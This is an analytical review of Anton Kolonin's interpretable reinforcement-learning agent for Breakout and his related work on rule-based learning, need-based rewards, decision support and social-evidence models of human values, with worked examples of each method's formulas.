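The rule-following player learned nothing and still averaged 553, because a program given the positions of the ball and paddle can play well by checking which side of the paddle the ball is on. The image processing therefore provides much of what a program needs to play well before learning starts. Kolonin's agent had 5,000 games to learn how to use the two positions, and in its better long run it reached about a third of the rule-following player's score. Kolonin acknowledges that his image processing is specific to the game and may give the agent an unfair advantage over systems that learn from raw pixels.

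Earlier work suggests how large the advantage could be. For HNeat, a method that evolves neural networks, Mnih and colleagues list a best Breakout score of 52 with a hand-made detector that supplied the locations and types of objects, and 4 with a pixel-based representation. In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an extra reward for keeping the paddle under the ball greatly sped up early learning, but stopped helping once the agent had mastered that skill. Kolonin's features don't include such a reward, but they give the agent little information about anything except the paddle and the ball.

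HNeat scored only 52 points despite having good features, so Kolonin's learning method deserves some of the credit for his agent's play. He attributes the method's efficiency to global feedback, but no run tests this, because he never gives the same positions and graph to an agent that passes reward back one step at a time. The systems he compares it with also differ in their inputs, their memory and often the rules of the game, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

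Splitting the game at every feedback event could also cause mistakes in Breakout. If the ball gets above the wall, it can break several bricks in quick succession, and the agent then credits whatever the paddle was doing in the few frames between hits. Comparing the agent with Q-learning on the same two positions, over all 30 seeds, would show whether the speed of global feedback makes up for such mistakes.

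### Reading the learned graph

Every state in the graph consists of quantities that a person can name, with no hidden variables. Kolonin distinguishes two resulting kinds of interpretability. *Local interpretability* means someone can trace a single action to the stored transition behind it, and see its utility, its evidence count and the alternatives the agent passed over. *Global interpretability* means someone can analyse the whole graph for patterns in the agent's behaviour.

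The local kind would be useful after a failure. If the agent missed a ball near the right-hand wall, an engineer could look up the last two states and find out whether the agent had found an exact match, borrowed a move from a similar position or guessed. A high utility with a low evidence count would suggest that the agent had relied on a few lucky games. The engineer could then correct or delete the entry. Kolonin also proposes linking the evidence counts to a system's logs, so that an auditor could check which events the agent had learned from. He further proposes removing rarely used transitions to save memory.

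The trace shows where a preference came from, but not whether the move was good. Under global feedback, a transition can have a high utility just because it often occurred shortly before a brick broke. An auditor would have to compare the transition with the alternatives, which the agent may not have tried often enough for a fair comparison.

Reading the whole graph is harder. The Atari screen is 160 pixels wide, so two horizontal positions alone allow up to 25,600 combinations. Including the agent's actions and feedback signals, or pairing each state with the one before it, allows even more. Many of these combinations never occur, but a trained graph could hold too many transitions for anyone to read. Kolonin doesn't report the size of any learned graph. He suggests process mining, a set of methods for finding patterns in records of events, but does not try it on Breakout. A good first test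 would be whether process mining can recover the rule that his hand-written player follows, which the graph contains only as thousands of separate cases.

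## Place in Kolonin's wider work, and reception

Before he presented the ping-pong agent, Kolonin argued for AI that people can inspect. In an article written in the first half of 2020 for the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank, he describes four weaknesses of neural networks and looks for alternatives that avoid them.

Kolonin's main complaint about neural networks is that their decisions come without reasons. A lender may have to justify refusing a loan, and a hospital may have to justify a dangerous operation. In his military example, a network launches a missile at a civilian plane, and people need to find the cause to stop it happening again. He adds that an explanation after the event can come too late, so when a mistake would be very serious, people need to check the system's knowledge before they rely on it.

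He also objects that networks generalize badly. A network trained on ordinary photographs may mistake a stranded whale for an elephant, or an elephant in the surf for a whale. Attackers can fool networks, sometimes by changing a single pixel. Networks can also forget what they have learned, so one that recognizes pedestrians may lose that ability when it is retrained on cows and dogs.

Kolonin's later agents address some of these problems better than others. An engineer can trace the Breakout agent's decision to a stored transition, and adding a new transition doesn't erase an old one. But the agent stores separate cases rather than general rules, and its similarity measure can treat opposite positions as nearly identical, which an attacker might exploit. Neural networks have also become much better at handling unfamiliar situations since 2020, so the argument for readable systems now rests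 mostly on the need to justify and check decisions.

### Anokhin's expectations and Vityaev's rules

In his article, Kolonin recommends, among the alternatives, the work of Evgenii Vityaev, a mathematician at the Sobolev Institute in Novosibirsk. Vityaev combines probabilistic logic with Anokhin's theory of functional systems. The 2021 agent's cycle of goals, actions and checks comes from the same theory.

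Anokhin held that an animal forms an image of the result it expects before it acts. A mechanism he called the acceptor of the result of action compares this image with what happens, and a match reinforces the behaviour. For example, someone reaching for a cup in the dark expects to feel the handle, and tries again if their fingers close on air. Kolonin and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper on decision support that an agent built this way could learn even when outside rewards are rare, late or missing.

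The 2021 agent gets no reward for predicting correctly. The later self-pong rerun doesn't show whether such a reward would help, because it kept the priority of Expectedness constant.

Vityaev's logic uses rules of the form "if these conditions hold, expect this result", each with a probability. In *Brain Principles Programming*, Vityaev, Kolonin and colleagues (2022) count a rule as causal only if removing any of its conditions lowers that probability. For example, if moving right leads to a hit 40% of the time, but 90% of the time when the ball is to the right of the racket, the rule should include the ball's position. It should not include "the rally has just started" if adding that condition leaves the probability at 90%. With real data, a statistical test filters out differences that could be due to chance.

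This kind of search could provide the generalization that the 2021 agent lacks, because it discards irrelevant details instead of storing whole states. It would still need "the ball is to the right of the racket" as one of its features. If it received only separate coordinates, it would have to learn a rule for each pair of positions.

Vityaev and colleagues demonstrate the method on 12 drawn digit shapes, each copied 30 times and shuffled without labels. Their program found 55,089 rules, then used them to add and remove features until nothing changed. It ended with 12 stable patterns, one for each shape. The test was easy in one respect, because all the copies of a shape were identical. It also shows how hard it can be to inspect a symbolic system, since even 12 shapes produced so many rules that hardly anyone could check them all, although a person can read any one of them.

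### The decision-support architecture

Kolonin worked with the neuroscience laboratory of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, to design a system that would advise people on decisions. The design combines Vityaev's rules and Anokhin's theory with five principles of brain activity from a 2021 Russian book on artificial general intelligence.

Kolonin and colleagues illustrate the principles with the example of a person holding a round object with their eyes closed. The brain expands a few clues into several possibilities, such as an orange, a billiard ball or an apple ("generation of complexity"). It compares these with what the hand feels ("relation"), and combines touch, weight, smell and the memory of being in a grocery shop ("locality-distribution"). It selects the strongest possibility ("heaviness"), and the person recognizes an apple, ignoring the details of this particular one ("approximation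 to the essence"). The principles are too general to program directly. Vityaev and colleagues acknowledge that even the book's mathematical version of them does not lead to algorithms, and offer their rules to fill this gap.

The authors cite the 2021 self-pong result to support using one design with many ontologies (an ontology is the set of things, properties and relations a system can describe). One small game is slim evidence for a design meant to cover psychotherapy, customer relations and project management. They also compare the way their system would correct its rules, after either success or failure, to global feedback.

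The psychotherapy example is a chatbot that would make a preliminary diagnosis. In a sample conversation, a client who has lost their job seems to blame themselves, so the program labels the thinking error "personalization" and asks whether the client was at fault. When the client says no but feels that all is lost, the program changes the label to "catastrophizing". A therapist could follow and correct each step. However, the authors made up the conversation and describe the chatbot as imaginary. They also call their example of an assistant for a project manager hypothetical, and leave building and fully testing the architecture to future work.

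One component had already sorted 2,784 real social network users, described by 36 characteristics, into 21 types, such as married women living in their home town who put family first. The authors suggest that a company could use such types to predict which offers its customers will accept, but do not test this.

The paper's four-stage plan for learning ping-pong is also only an illustration. Pivovarov and Shumsky have built something close to its second stage, learning to control the racket, in MARTI-5. Their program measures how much the agent's last action helps to predict each value that might represent the agent:

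PMI = log₂ [P(next value | last value, action) / P(next value | last value)]

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If knowing the action raises the probability of the next value from 0.3 to 0.9, the PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. An opponent's racket moves much the same way whatever the agent does, so its PMI is close to zero. The program treats a value as part of the agent if its average PMI is at least 1 bit, which corresponds to doubling the probability.

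### Rewards based on needs

Kolonin and Krykov extend the 2021 design into a model of the "psyche", which they describe as an agent's operating system, with intelligence as the part that makes decisions. Instead of receiving a reward from outside, the agent calculates one from changes in its needs. Each need has a long-term priority x, and the priorities together make up the agent's "personality profile". Each also has a current level y, which shows how far the need is from being met. The reinforcement is

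r = x · (y before − y after)

The dot means that the agent multiplies each need's improvement by its priority and adds the results. Suppose a delivery robot with a low battery stops to charge beside a busy road, and safety has three times the priority of energy.

| | Energy | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority x | 1 | 3 |
| Unmet need before | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Unmet need after | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Contribution to r | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9 |

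The total is −0.3, so the robot learns to avoid charging there. If both priorities were 1, the total would be +0.3 and it would learn to charge there.

This is still fairly close to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the formula combines the list of needs into a single number, r, which a Q-learning agent could use as its reward. The benefit is that a person can see and change the priorities, for example to make the robot more cautious.

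The formula also counts only changes in need. Oddly, a robot whose need for energy stays at 0.9 therefore gets a reinforcement of zero, the same as one whose need stays at 0.1. If the need rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and falls back to 0.2, the penalty and the reward cancel out. A separate penalty for the level of unmet need would distinguish a robot that is always nearly out of power from one that is always well charged. Kolonin and Krykov do add terms for accurate prediction and for saving energy, but neither makes this distinction.

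They suggest that the agent choose what to do next by multiplying the utility of each possible next state by that state's probability, estimated from the evidence counts. For a given recent history, this ranks the states the same way as multiplying utility by the evidence count. Kolonin tried the evidence-count setting in Breakout and left it off.

Kolonin and Krykov also return to the problem of converting knowledge between symbols and network weights. They cite *Tensor Logic*, a 2025 paper in which the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposes one language for expressing both symbolic and neural systems, and infer that an agent could convert knowledge in both directions. A shared language would help, but researchers would still have to find which of a trained network's weights stand for "tail". Kolonin and Krykov leave for future work the related problem of turning the agent's learned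 graph into program logic that people can read and adjust.

### Social evidence and human values

Kolonin's work on how people influence each other's beliefs goes back to at least 2015. In *Cognitive architecture and behavioral model based on social evidence and resource constraints* (Kolonin, 2026), he develops it into a design for agents that are consistent with human values. He calls the 2021 chapter a "previous attempt" at an architecture for experiential learning, and leaves combining the two designs to future work.

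The idea is that an agent should get its values from people's beliefs and relationships, instead of from a list of rules or a mass of training data. Its knowledge has four overlapping parts: core beliefs that it does not question, social ties, incoming evidence, and an "imagination" that holds uncertain conclusions drawn from the rest. It scores a possible action by multiplying two weighted averages:

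score = fit with the agent's beliefs × approval by the people it trusts

Suppose an action has an average fit of 0.8. The agent trusts one person fully and another half as much, and expects approval of 0.9 from the first and 0.3 from the second. The social average is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.5 = 0.7, so the score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Because the formula multiplies the averages, an action scores zero if no one the agent trusts approves of it, however well it fits the agent's own beliefs.

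Computing these scores takes time, and it takes longer with more beliefs and people. Kolonin therefore has the agent estimate the time in advance. The agent can reduce it by forgetting weak beliefs or ignoring people with whom it has little in common.

He tested the effect of these savings in a simulation with five agents and six leisure activities. Two agents initially liked aikido and basketball, two others shared different tastes, and the fifth had something in common with both pairs. In each of three rounds, every agent broadcast its preferences, and the others adjusted their own towards them in proportion to how similar they already were. With no limits, all five soon agreed. When agents ignored anyone whose similarity was below 0.5, they split into two groups, and the fifth agent joined the aikido and basketball pair.

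The split follows almost directly from the threshold. The fifth agent's starting preferences give it a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each member of that pair, but only 0.35 and 0.29 with the other two agents, so it ignored those two from the start. Kolonin interprets the results as confirming the psychologist Solomon Asch's findings on conformity. The results show that Kolonin's model can produce conformity, but they aren't new evidence about people.

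To help an agent match human values, the paper offers a way to represent whose opinions count and by how much, in a form a person could inspect. It does not test whether an agent using the formula acts as people would want. The closest practical example is Kolonin's Aigents assistant, which learns a user's interests and social connections from online activity and recommends things to read. Recommending an article someone will like is much easier than acting on their behalf when their interests conflict with other people's.

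The design also makes an agent's values depend on those it interacts with. In the simulation, when the whole group reached agreement, the result was closer to the views of whoever had spoken last. Kolonin describes four ways to manipulate beliefs: repeating a claim, attributing it to a trusted person, showing that many people accept it, and building up seemingly unrelated facts before connecting them to the target. He suggests using them to help someone stop smoking, and warns that social engineers use them too. The same techniques should work on an agent that follows his formula. Its core beliefs would offer only limited protection, because a well-supported idea can eventually become one of them.

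### Publication and citations

The AGI 2021 conference accepted 36 of 50 submissions. Kolonin sat on its programme committee, and two of the three editors of the proceedings, Ben Goertzel and Matthew Iklé, co-wrote a 2022 paper about reputation systems with him. Acceptance is therefore limited evidence of interest from outside his circle.

The papers on decision support, needs and social evidence all cite the 2021 chapter, and Kolonin is an author of all three. Pivovarov and Shumsky do not cite him in the MARTI-5 paper, although their project is similar to his.

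*A Universal Knowledge Model and Cognitive Architecture for Prototyping AGI* (Sukhobokov, Belousov and colleagues, 2024) lists 42 architectures intended for artificial general intelligence. The list does not include Kolonin's 2021 design, but it includes another system from the same conference proceedings. It also includes a 2020 architecture by Vityaev, Alexander Demin and a Y. A. Kolonin, whose initials differ from Anton Kolonin's.

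Sukhobokov and colleagues named 16 functions that a human-level system would need, and found no existing architecture with more than 60% of them. The 2021 agent has a few, including goals, learning and control of movement, but lacks others, such as ethical assessment, social interaction and reflection.
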